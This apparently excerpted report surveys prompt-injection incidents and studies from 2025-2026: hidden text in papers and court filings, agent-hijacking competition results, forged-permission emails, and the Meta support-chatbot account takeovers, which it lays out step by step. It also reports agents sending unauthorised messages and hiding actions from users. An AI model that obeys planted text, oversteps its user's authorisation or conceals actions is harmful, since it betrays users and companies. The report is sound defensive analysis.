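Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before they accept it. Most forbid reviewers from copying their reviews from a chatbot, but some reviewers do so anyway. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 papers awaiting review with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as orders to give only positive feedback, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. There is no evidence that any of these instructions got a paper accepted.

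Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested how well such text might work. He gave ten models 1,000 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and planted a short note calling each paper either very good or very bad. The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured acceptance for six of the models.

| Model | No planted text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
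|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The conference's human reviewers gave a favourable rating 43 percent of the time. The planted text barely changed the ratings from Llama and DeepSeek, but more than half of those ratings were scores that didn't exist on the review form, so a reviewer looking for a shortcut would have had little use for them.

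*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt from a real paper on GPT-4o and found no clear benefit, because the model's review was already very positive. This is compatible with Keuper's results, in which several models gave nearly every paper a favourable review, so hidden praise had little room to help. The hidden text that asked for unfavourable reviews shows better how much control the planted words had, although authors have no reason to put such text in their own papers. Reviewers may be able to weaken the attack by asking the chatbot for criticism. When *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) tried this, the hidden prompts didn't change the output.

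The best evidence from real use comes from the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), who hid text themselves to catch reviewers who broke the rules. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they put an invisible instruction in every submitted paper, telling any AI reviewer to use two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. As a penalty, the organisers rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers.

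The hidden text therefore changed hundreds of real reviews, and the people who submitted them didn't notice the phrases or didn't remove them. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. An author could reach the same careless reviewers with hidden text that asks for praise. But a request for two odd phrases is easier to satisfy than a request for a better verdict, and each paper has several reviewers.

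### Court filings

A Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding white text on a white background in a petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The text instructed the court's AI tools to review the petition without challenging it. The attempt failed because the court discovered the command.

In July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer, suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut, submitted a filing with tiny white text that directed any AI system to agree with the plaintiff. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed attempt at prompt injection against an American court. The court found the text after noticing unusual blank space on the page, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

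The hidden text had no chance of influencing the judge, Walter Spader Jr., because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. When 404 Media gave the document to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked about the hidden text, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single test of one chatbot. The plaintiff told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI.

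Spader let the case continue but required the plaintiff to file on paper from then on. He didn't think the attempt's failure excused it, and he compared the hidden message to secretly communicating with a juror. He also pointed out that a filing is addressed to the opposing party as well as the court. The opposing lawyers may well use a chatbot to summarise it, even if the judge doesn't.

### When instructions to AI readers are legitimate

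Some people who hide text argue that they are only responding to someone else's use of AI. The applicant who got five interviews told The Star that if agencies may screen CVs with AI, he may write his CV for the AI. Keuper notes that some commentators have defended hidden prompts in papers as "self-defense" against lazy reviewers. ICML's organisers rejected this argument in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared hiding a prompt to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They did accept hidden prompts meant to detect AI reviews.

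Not everyone agrees with that exception. In 2026 NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review needs. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

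Owners of ordinary websites may find their instructions to chatbots easier to justify. A shop might ask chatbots to give the date when they quote its prices, and a clinic might ask them to tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. These instructions concern the owner's own information, and most users would want a chatbot to follow them. A company with a "Summarize with AI" button could argue that it only suggests a prompt, which the user chooses to send. That is a fair defence of the request for a summary, but not of the request to remember the company, because a user who wants one article summarised hasn't agreed to a lasting preference.

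A useful test is whether the owner would show the instruction to the person it affects. The clinic could print its request at the top of the page, but the *Guardian*'s camera page would lose its effect if shoppers could read the instruction to ignore bad reviews. Courts and conferences can enforce this test because somebody may still read the original document and can punish the author, but a shopper, patient or news reader often sees only the chatbot's answer.

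## Late 2025 to 2026: how often attacks succeed and whether users can tell

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it does. To measure the success rate, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, ran a public competition with several AI laboratories and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts, or about 3 percent, succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

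The participants competed for $40,000 in prizes across 41 scenarios. In some, the agent used tools such as email, and in others it wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, as the agent was about to read an outside email, file or web page. Participants could write part of that content and had to use it to make the agent take one specified harmful action in its next turn.

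### Attacks that the user must not notice

In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contained a message about an important contract deadline and a marketing email that the participant controlled. To succeed, the participant had to make the assistant mark the deadline message as read and omit it from its summary. The user would get a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

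A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer, and the attempt counted as a failure if the answer revealed the planted text or the action. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the first check, so users might have been able to notice a successful attack in those.

The table separates the two steps for four models. For the Claude models, the first column is a calculation from the other two.

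| Model | Agent did the harmful action (% of attempts) | Answer then passed the check (% of those) | Counted as a success (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 53 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2 | 24 | 0.5 |

The published rates therefore leave out many attacks that did what the attacker wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action about four times as often as its published rate of 0.5 percent, but in roughly three quarters of those cases its answer failed the check. A user who read such an answer carefully might have noticed in time to restore an email or cancel an order. Some of these answers may have kept quiet about the action and still failed, because certain scenarios also required the agent to actively mislead the user.

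### How well the rates describe real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, including details such as the identifier of the email to hide. A stranger writing to an office worker would not have this information. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, and ten of the 13 models answered without first reasoning step by step.

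Although these conditions support calling the rate an "upper bound", a practised attacker would do better than the average, which counts every attempt, including a novice's first try. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, both about five times the models' rates in the competition. Including attacks that had already worked against the model being tested raised these figures, but a criminal would also reuse attacks that had worked before.

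The reruns also showed that a model's resistance to weak attackers is a poor predictor of its resistance to strong ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus. Someone skilled enough to beat the most resistant model may therefore not need to know which chatbot a victim uses. One participant's template, with a few words changed, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

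Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution. But the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios, yet their models did notably worse. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the differences.

In these results, a model's capability was only a weak guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85 percent on a test of very hard science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. The researchers conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

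The competition also could not measure slow attacks, because the agent had only one turn to respond. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to the next. The test of planted memories in OpenClaw does test such attacks. Its success rates were far higher than the competition's, but the two are hard to compare because the OpenClaw attacks came from a model trained to produce them.

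### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 39 percent after 100 attempts at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent, and 83 percent after 20 attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 percent.

This formula can be far off, as the competition's own data show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios (the published rates exclude four from a trial round). If they had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324, and the formula would predict at least one success in about 80 percent of scenarios. Participants succeeded in only 13 of the 37, or 35 percent. The successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak, and every attempt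 in the other 24 failed.

Anthropic's own tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached 86 percent by the tenth.

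An average can hide this kind of variation. Suppose that attacks succeed 36 percent of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never succeed on the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 18 percent, but however many times an attacker tries, the attacks can't succeed on more than half of the tasks. An employer can't tell from the average alone whether its own use of the agent falls in the safe half.

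Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one. The tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. In the competition, participants could watch the agent's response and revise their text before they asked for a verdict. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no response, which makes learning harder, but they can open an account with the same chatbot and practise there.

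Repetition also matters when one attacker sends the same text to many people. When the researchers repeated attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked on that model again at least half the time. A successful email could therefore work on a large share of the assistants that read it in similar circumstances, though a poor one might fail on all of them.

The expected number of successful attacks on a company is the number that reach its agents multiplied by the success rate. The competition measured only the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside texts a day, but that is true only if some of those texts are attacks.

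### What the developers measure

AI developers publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, shows a fivefold improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on coding agents, according to Digital Applied (2026). On 3 August, OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6, which comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results.

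| Model | Test | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | 2.09 |
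| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, attacker adapts | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by an automated attacker | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | 2.94 |

This table is a poor basis for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies used different tasks and attackers. Even figures from the same company aren't always comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 has a worse coding result than the older Opus 4.6, but that may only mean that Anthropic attacked it harder. The 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more informative because it comes from the same comparison as the 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8.

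Differences between tests of the same model are a better guide to risk. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer. Safeguards reduced that success rate by about a quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. Direct attacks mostly threaten the operator, so the indirect rate is the relevant one for people who connect an inbox or let an agent browse. TechRepublic stresses that these percentages measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

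OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out a month after the GPT-5.6 update, and Anthropic again tested resistance to prompt injection before it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in making its benchmark look tougher than others, but if the claim is right, the model withstood every other known test. PromptArmor's tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, so a model that does well on shorter tests may still be vulnerable in such work.

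### Attackers who adapt

A defence can score well because the test used attacks that it was built to stop. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others, as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 percent. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and changes it based on the result. Benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks don't test this adaptation, and they go out of date as developers train their models against those attacks.

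In a test published in May 2026, prompt injections succeeded far more often when the attacker could revise them after each failure. The computer scientists Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, set up an email assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it 150 tasks that involved only reading, such as summarising the day's messages. Each inbox held an email that asked for a reply and falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to send one. The first, unrefined emails worked in under 1 percent of cases. Then a second copy of Claude wrote new ones, using feedback from a judge on why each had failed. With up to three series of 15 tries per task, it succeeded in 96.7 percent of tasks.

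Most of that gain came before any trial and error. The attacking model's first email already worked 61.4 percent of the time, because the researchers had told it what kind of false claim the assistant was likely to accept. The most effective kind was a forged earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

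In this test, the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which told it to send email without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email the user had not authorised, and in the examples that email was a routine confirmation. The test doesn't show that the same assistant would have transferred money or forwarded a contract, but a company that gave an assistant similar freedom over payments would still have good reason to worry.

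### False permission without a planted command

Many defences look for an order to ignore earlier instructions, but the emails in this test contained none. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant has to act on ordinary business information like this to be useful, but if it believes every such claim, it will pay refunds that nobody approved.

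To test existing detectors, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or said that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5.

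This test is slightly unfair to the detectors, which are given only the email. Whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user or the department head actually said, so no detector can judge every such claim correctly from the email alone. The result still matters to companies that buy these detectors, because a product can catch nearly every planted command and miss the lie about the refund.

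The researchers also gave the same emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, after the user had asked only for a summary. It replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 50 percent of those that didn't. The false claim made only a small difference, and the main problem was that the model often went beyond its user's request. SecAlign, a version of the same model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 85 percent of the others. These results cover one older model and one training method, so they don't show that safety training usually makes the problem worse.

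Agents can do things the user hasn't authorised even when there is no attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal job, which the user had authorised, and to message an outside contact, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user also stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude never sent it. GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12 percent of cases, which was less often than the newer GPT-5.4 had without that instruction.

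### Whether some attacks will always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, and they give a short proof. Applied to the refund example, the proof supposes that the agent receives exactly the same information whether the department head approved the refund or the sender is lying. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It pays the liar with probability p and turns away the honest employee with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50 percent or higher.

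The proof is correct, but it applies only when the agent has the same information in both situations, and often the agent can get more. If it could look up the request in the company's expenses system, it would see whether the department head had approved it. Ordinary software could even check the forged message from the user, which worked so well on Claude, against the user's sent mail. The researchers accept that checks like these can remove the ambiguity, but reply that each one covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing others. They don't prove that every real system contains an ambiguous case, so the word "may" in the paper's title is important.

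The proof also lets an operator choose which mistake its agent will make. The agent could refuse every unverified request for money and accept every unverified request to confirm a meeting. Some honest employees would wait longer for their refunds and some liars would get a meeting confirmed, but nobody would lose much. Or the agent could ask the user, though approval prompts have drawbacks too. The proof does rule out an assistant that handles everything on its own, checks nothing and never makes a serious mistake, which is roughly what some people hope to get from a personal agent.

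Lowering the success rate helps even if some attacks will always get through, because many attackers are looking for any victim they can find. When such an attacker sends out a million emails, a tenfold drop in the success rate means roughly a tenth as many victims. The attacker also needs more attempts for each success, on average about 12 at a success rate of 8.5 percent and about 200 at 0.5 percent. Each extra attempt gives a spam filter or an alert employee another chance to catch the attack.

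There is also evidence of progress. When the Gray Swan researchers repeated the competition's successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be partly because participants had designed some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. Lower rates help least against an attacker who wants a particular company's data and has the resources to practise. For that company, what the agent can do when an attack eventually works matters more than the success rate.

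### What a user could notice

The competition's concealment rule assumes that people read only the agent's final answer. Many agents also display a record of the steps they took, where a user could find a strange action. Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. They say the same of the model's written reasoning, which the leading developers usually don't show to users in full. Their view is plausible, but a language model judged the answers in the competition, and nobody tested what real users would notice.

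Users would notice attacks more easily if the agent warned them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,300 emails containing attacks that people had written for an earlier contest. They asked two models, Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Llama flagged 89.8 percent of the attacks, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6 percent. Neither model sent the email that the attacker wanted, so a test that counted only harmful actions would have rated them equally safe. But SecAlign would have left its user unaware of almost half of the attacks, with no reason to block the sender or warn colleagues.

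An agent can't warn its user about an attack that has fooled it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised one of the unrefined emails as a prompt injection. When a refined version quoted a forged message from the user giving permission, Claude reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" it. If the user had then asked Claude to explain its actions, it might well have given the same reason. In the OpenClaw tests, asking GPT-5.4 for a report exposed nearly every attack, but those attacks depended on the agent not mentioning what it had saved. If an agent believes it had permission, the user has to notice that the permission was false.

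ICML's organisers used hidden text to catch 506 reviewers, which gives some evidence about whether people notice prompt injection. These reviewers were probably more careless than most users, but they were experts in machine learning and could read the odd phrases in the text. By contrast, the user in the email scenario would have to notice that a message was missing.

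## Spring and summer 2026: customer-service chatbots and the Instagram takeovers

In 2023 a customer got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. People treated it as a joke because the chatbot could only write messages. Reuters brought the case up again in June 2026, in *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), after strangers took over people's Instagram accounts through a support chatbot with much more power to act.

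In the attacks on mailboxes and browsers, the person chatting was the victim, but someone chatting with a customer-service chatbot may be attacking the operator and its other customers. An employee's assistant can usually open only what the employee can, which limits what an attacker can steal. A customer-service chatbot may have access to every customer's records, and anyone can start a chat with it, so the system has to verify who is asking before the chatbot opens or changes an account.

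In a 2025 test, Zenity, whose researchers later attacked Atlas, built a replica of a customer-service agent from the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce test system. Zenity then got the agent to give out complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The test put no real customers at risk.

### An assistant that could reset passwords

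Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had long offered little human help to people who lost their accounts. In March 2026 it released an AI support assistant. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would help resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings. Meta introduced these features on Facebook first and planned to extend them to Instagram, but it was already offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in to either service.

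People who can't log in are the ones who most need account support, and they are also the hardest to tell apart from thieves. A video that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram showed how a thief could exploit this. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, and Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, describe the steps:

1. The attacker faked a location near the account owner's home and opened a chat with the assistant.
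2. The attacker asked it to add a new email address to the owner's account.
3. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker typed the code into the chat.
4. The assistant displayed a button for resetting the password. The attacker chose a new password and locked the owner out.

The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at their own address, and nothing else in the exchange tested whether they had any connection with the account. The request didn't need clever wording either. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the 404 Media article that broke the story on 1 June, quotes an example in which the attacker politely gave a username and an email address and thanked the assistant.

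In its launch announcement, Meta had also described an AI system that prevented an account takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. That was part of Meta's early tests, and Meta did not say in the announcement that the system would supervise the support assistant.

### The number of accounts and their owners

The thefts from Copilot and ChatGPT were researchers' demonstrations, but this attack probably had thousands of victims. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Hackers may have known about the flaw for longer. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that 404 Media saw Telegram messages suggesting the flaw was several months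 old.

Meta describes its count as a maximum, but the newsletter that first reported the filing presented it as a minimum, writing that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people (this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had not switched on multi-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners recovering their accounts. SecurityWeek reports that the same caution applies to the national filing's total.

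An intruder could have read the account owner's private messages and seen their date of birth, contact details and linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. People who had exchanged messages with the owner may have had their information exposed too.

Some of the attackers wanted publicity. On the weekend of 30-31 May, pro-Iranian images appeared on the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and on the dormant account of the Obama White House. Meta confirmed that the White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). The security company Fortra reported that attackers also took over the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account and posted nude photos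 on it.

Other hackers wanted to make money from short Instagram names, such as common first names and the names of countries, which collectors buy for thousands of dollars. Thieves used to get these names by phishing the owner or bribing a phone company's staff, but now they could get them by asking a chatbot. The Telegram account that posted the video claimed that hackers had taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Nobody outside the group has confirmed that figure, but The Next Web found that hackers were advertising names for sale.

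### Multi-factor authentication and Meta's response

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled multi-factor authentication. Some victims claimed that the attackers had got past it. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* and CPO Magazine repeated the victims' claim.

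Meta's version is more likely to be right, because the hackers who released the video said the same thing and had no reason to invent a limit on their own method. People may also have confused the code that the assistant sent to the attacker's address with the second login check that an owner sets up in advance. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the takeover. The owner would still have had to deal with a password that someone else had changed.

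Meta said in its letter that on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link the tool had generated. It then forced the affected accounts through a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue, according to the BBC's *Instagram AI chatbot tricked by hackers to give access to others’ accounts*.

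The next day more users reported losing their accounts, though some may have lost them before the fix and noticed only afterwards. Members of the Telegram groups claimed that the method still worked, but sellers of a secret method have a reason to say so. Some developers thought Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat. Meta's account is more specific than these rumours, but it comes from the company whose fix was in doubt.

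### The dispute over whether it was prompt injection

Experts told Reuters that the attack was prompt injection. Willison (2026), who coined the term, thought the case "hardly even qualifies". In his view, Meta had simply connected its support system to a chatbot that could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". SecurityWeek called the problem a logic flaw and a classic confused deputy.

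In its letter, Meta also said that the assistant "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate, ordinary code that should have compared the address in the request with the one on file. This explanation defends the reputation of an AI product that Meta intends to relaunch, but it doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, since Meta built both parts.

The attack was prompt injection if Meta had told the assistant to confirm the customer's identity and the attackers persuaded it not to. If Meta had instead told it to pass on any address it received and leave the check to other software, the assistant followed its instructions and the other software failed. The second explanation fits the attackers' request better, because they falsely claimed ownership but did not try to override any rules. Willison's description is therefore more convincing than Reuters' label, at least for the cases shown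 in public.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher and writer, expected that Meta had blocked this tactic, but he thought that many others remained and that nobody could block the whole class of them. He concluded that such chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

His conclusion is sound for a chatbot that decides who owns an account, but too broad for one that only passes the customer's request to software that makes the decision. If that software sends reset links only to an address already on file, an attacker gains nothing by persuading the chatbot, because the chatbot can't change the destination. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", and that criticism holds whatever the attack is called. Meta has promised to fix the address check before it brings the tool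 back.

A check outside the model would also protect a company from mistakes by its human staff. Ian Goldin, a researcher at Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that criminals have long tricked human support workers into giving them access to accounts. The Next Web wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first. Many would have, but a check in the software can block access even when an employee or a chatbot has been tricked.

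A strict check also turns away honest customers who have lost access to their old email accounts. Meta would need a slower way to handle these cases, perhaps by checking an identity document, or by sending a warning to the old address and waiting before it restores access.

### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

The security company Blue41 tested the AI assistant of the Dutch online bank bunq and published the results on 29 April 2026. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sent a customer two cents and planted text in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description with the other records. It then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. An identity check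 would not have stopped this attack, because the person in the chat was the real customer.

This was a controlled test of indirect injection, and Blue41 and bunq confirmed together that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw. A criminal would have needed the customer's account details and a bank account to send the money from, which might have left a trail. But the message could mention the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email can't do.

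The bank already had filters to catch planted instructions, and they easily recognised a crude attempt. The successful text looked like a normal payment description, and its effect showed only when the assistant combined it with the other records. Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank, including withholding payment descriptions from the assistant when a question doesn't require them and restricting the links the assistant can show. Blue41 also recommends monitoring what assistants do, a service that security companies like it can sell.

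### De Ceukelaire's tests of support chatbots

Meta's missing check was not unusual. Inti De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. He spent a few weekends testing customer-service agents, and the flaws he found earned more than $50,000 in rewards. He presented them in August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published the following month, describes the work.

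Many support chatbots can email a customer a copy of the conversation. De Ceukelaire found one that also accepted replies by email but did not properly check who had sent them. He could pose as a customer and make the chatbot send that customer a phishing message from the company's real support address. If a chatbot could also look up bills or edit a profile, the same weakness could let a stranger give it instructions in the customer's name and, in some cases, receive the private reply.

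Other findings involved flaws in the checks themselves, which a better language model would not fix. One chatbot required a code before changing a phone number and limited the number of guesses, but a flaw in how it compared email addresses gave an attacker extra attempts. In another case, an attacker could log in to their own account and receive another customer's data because two parts of the company's software read the same email address differently.

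Some companies rely on an employee to approve what the chatbot proposes. De Ceukelaire showed that the employee and the chatbot may see different versions of the same email, so the employee approves a harmless-looking request while the chatbot acts on a different one. In another example, the attacker's email included a forged earlier reply from the support team, and the chatbot treated it as approval for a $4,200 refund.

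An attacker could also mislead customers without contacting them. Some support chatbots search the company's website, including its public forum, for answers. De Ceukelaire added a comment about a discount code that did not exist. The chatbot could then offer the code to customers and cite the comment as if it were company policy. The company would have to honour the discount or disappoint those customers.

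Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe selected successes, so their account can't show how common these weaknesses are, but the rewards suggest that companies accepted many of the reports as real flaws. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) concludes that a small business's chatbot is open to misuse if nothing verifies who is asking for an action, even if the chatbot has no prompt injection problem. Heaton suggests that owners list everything their chatbot can do, as well as everything it can say.

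### Customers' trust and the company's name

Meta's shares fell more than 5 percent after the Instagram attacks became public. Reuters linked the fall to the incident, although investors were already worried about how much Meta was spending on AI. The damage can also reach a business that had no part in running the chatbot. Sephora's followers saw nude photos under its name because Meta's support system had failed.

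Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that it took five to ten minutes to get her account back. Another victim spent six hours trying to reach a person, received four broken links from the assistant, and complained on X that "one AI stole it and another can't fix it", in a post quoted by CPO Magazine. In March, before the takeovers became public, Meta had reported that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were positive about it.

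Regaining customers' confidence is harder when the company's own messages resemble an attack. On the assistant's product page, Meta warns about suspicious emails made to look as if they come from the company. After the takeovers, Meta had to alert thousands of people to suspicious activity and tell them to reset their passwords, and a careful user might well have ignored these real messages.

Banks commonly tell customers not to trust a link in an email and to open the bank's app instead. In the bunq test, a customer who followed that advice would have found the phishing message in the app.

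## 2026: what attackers have been found doing

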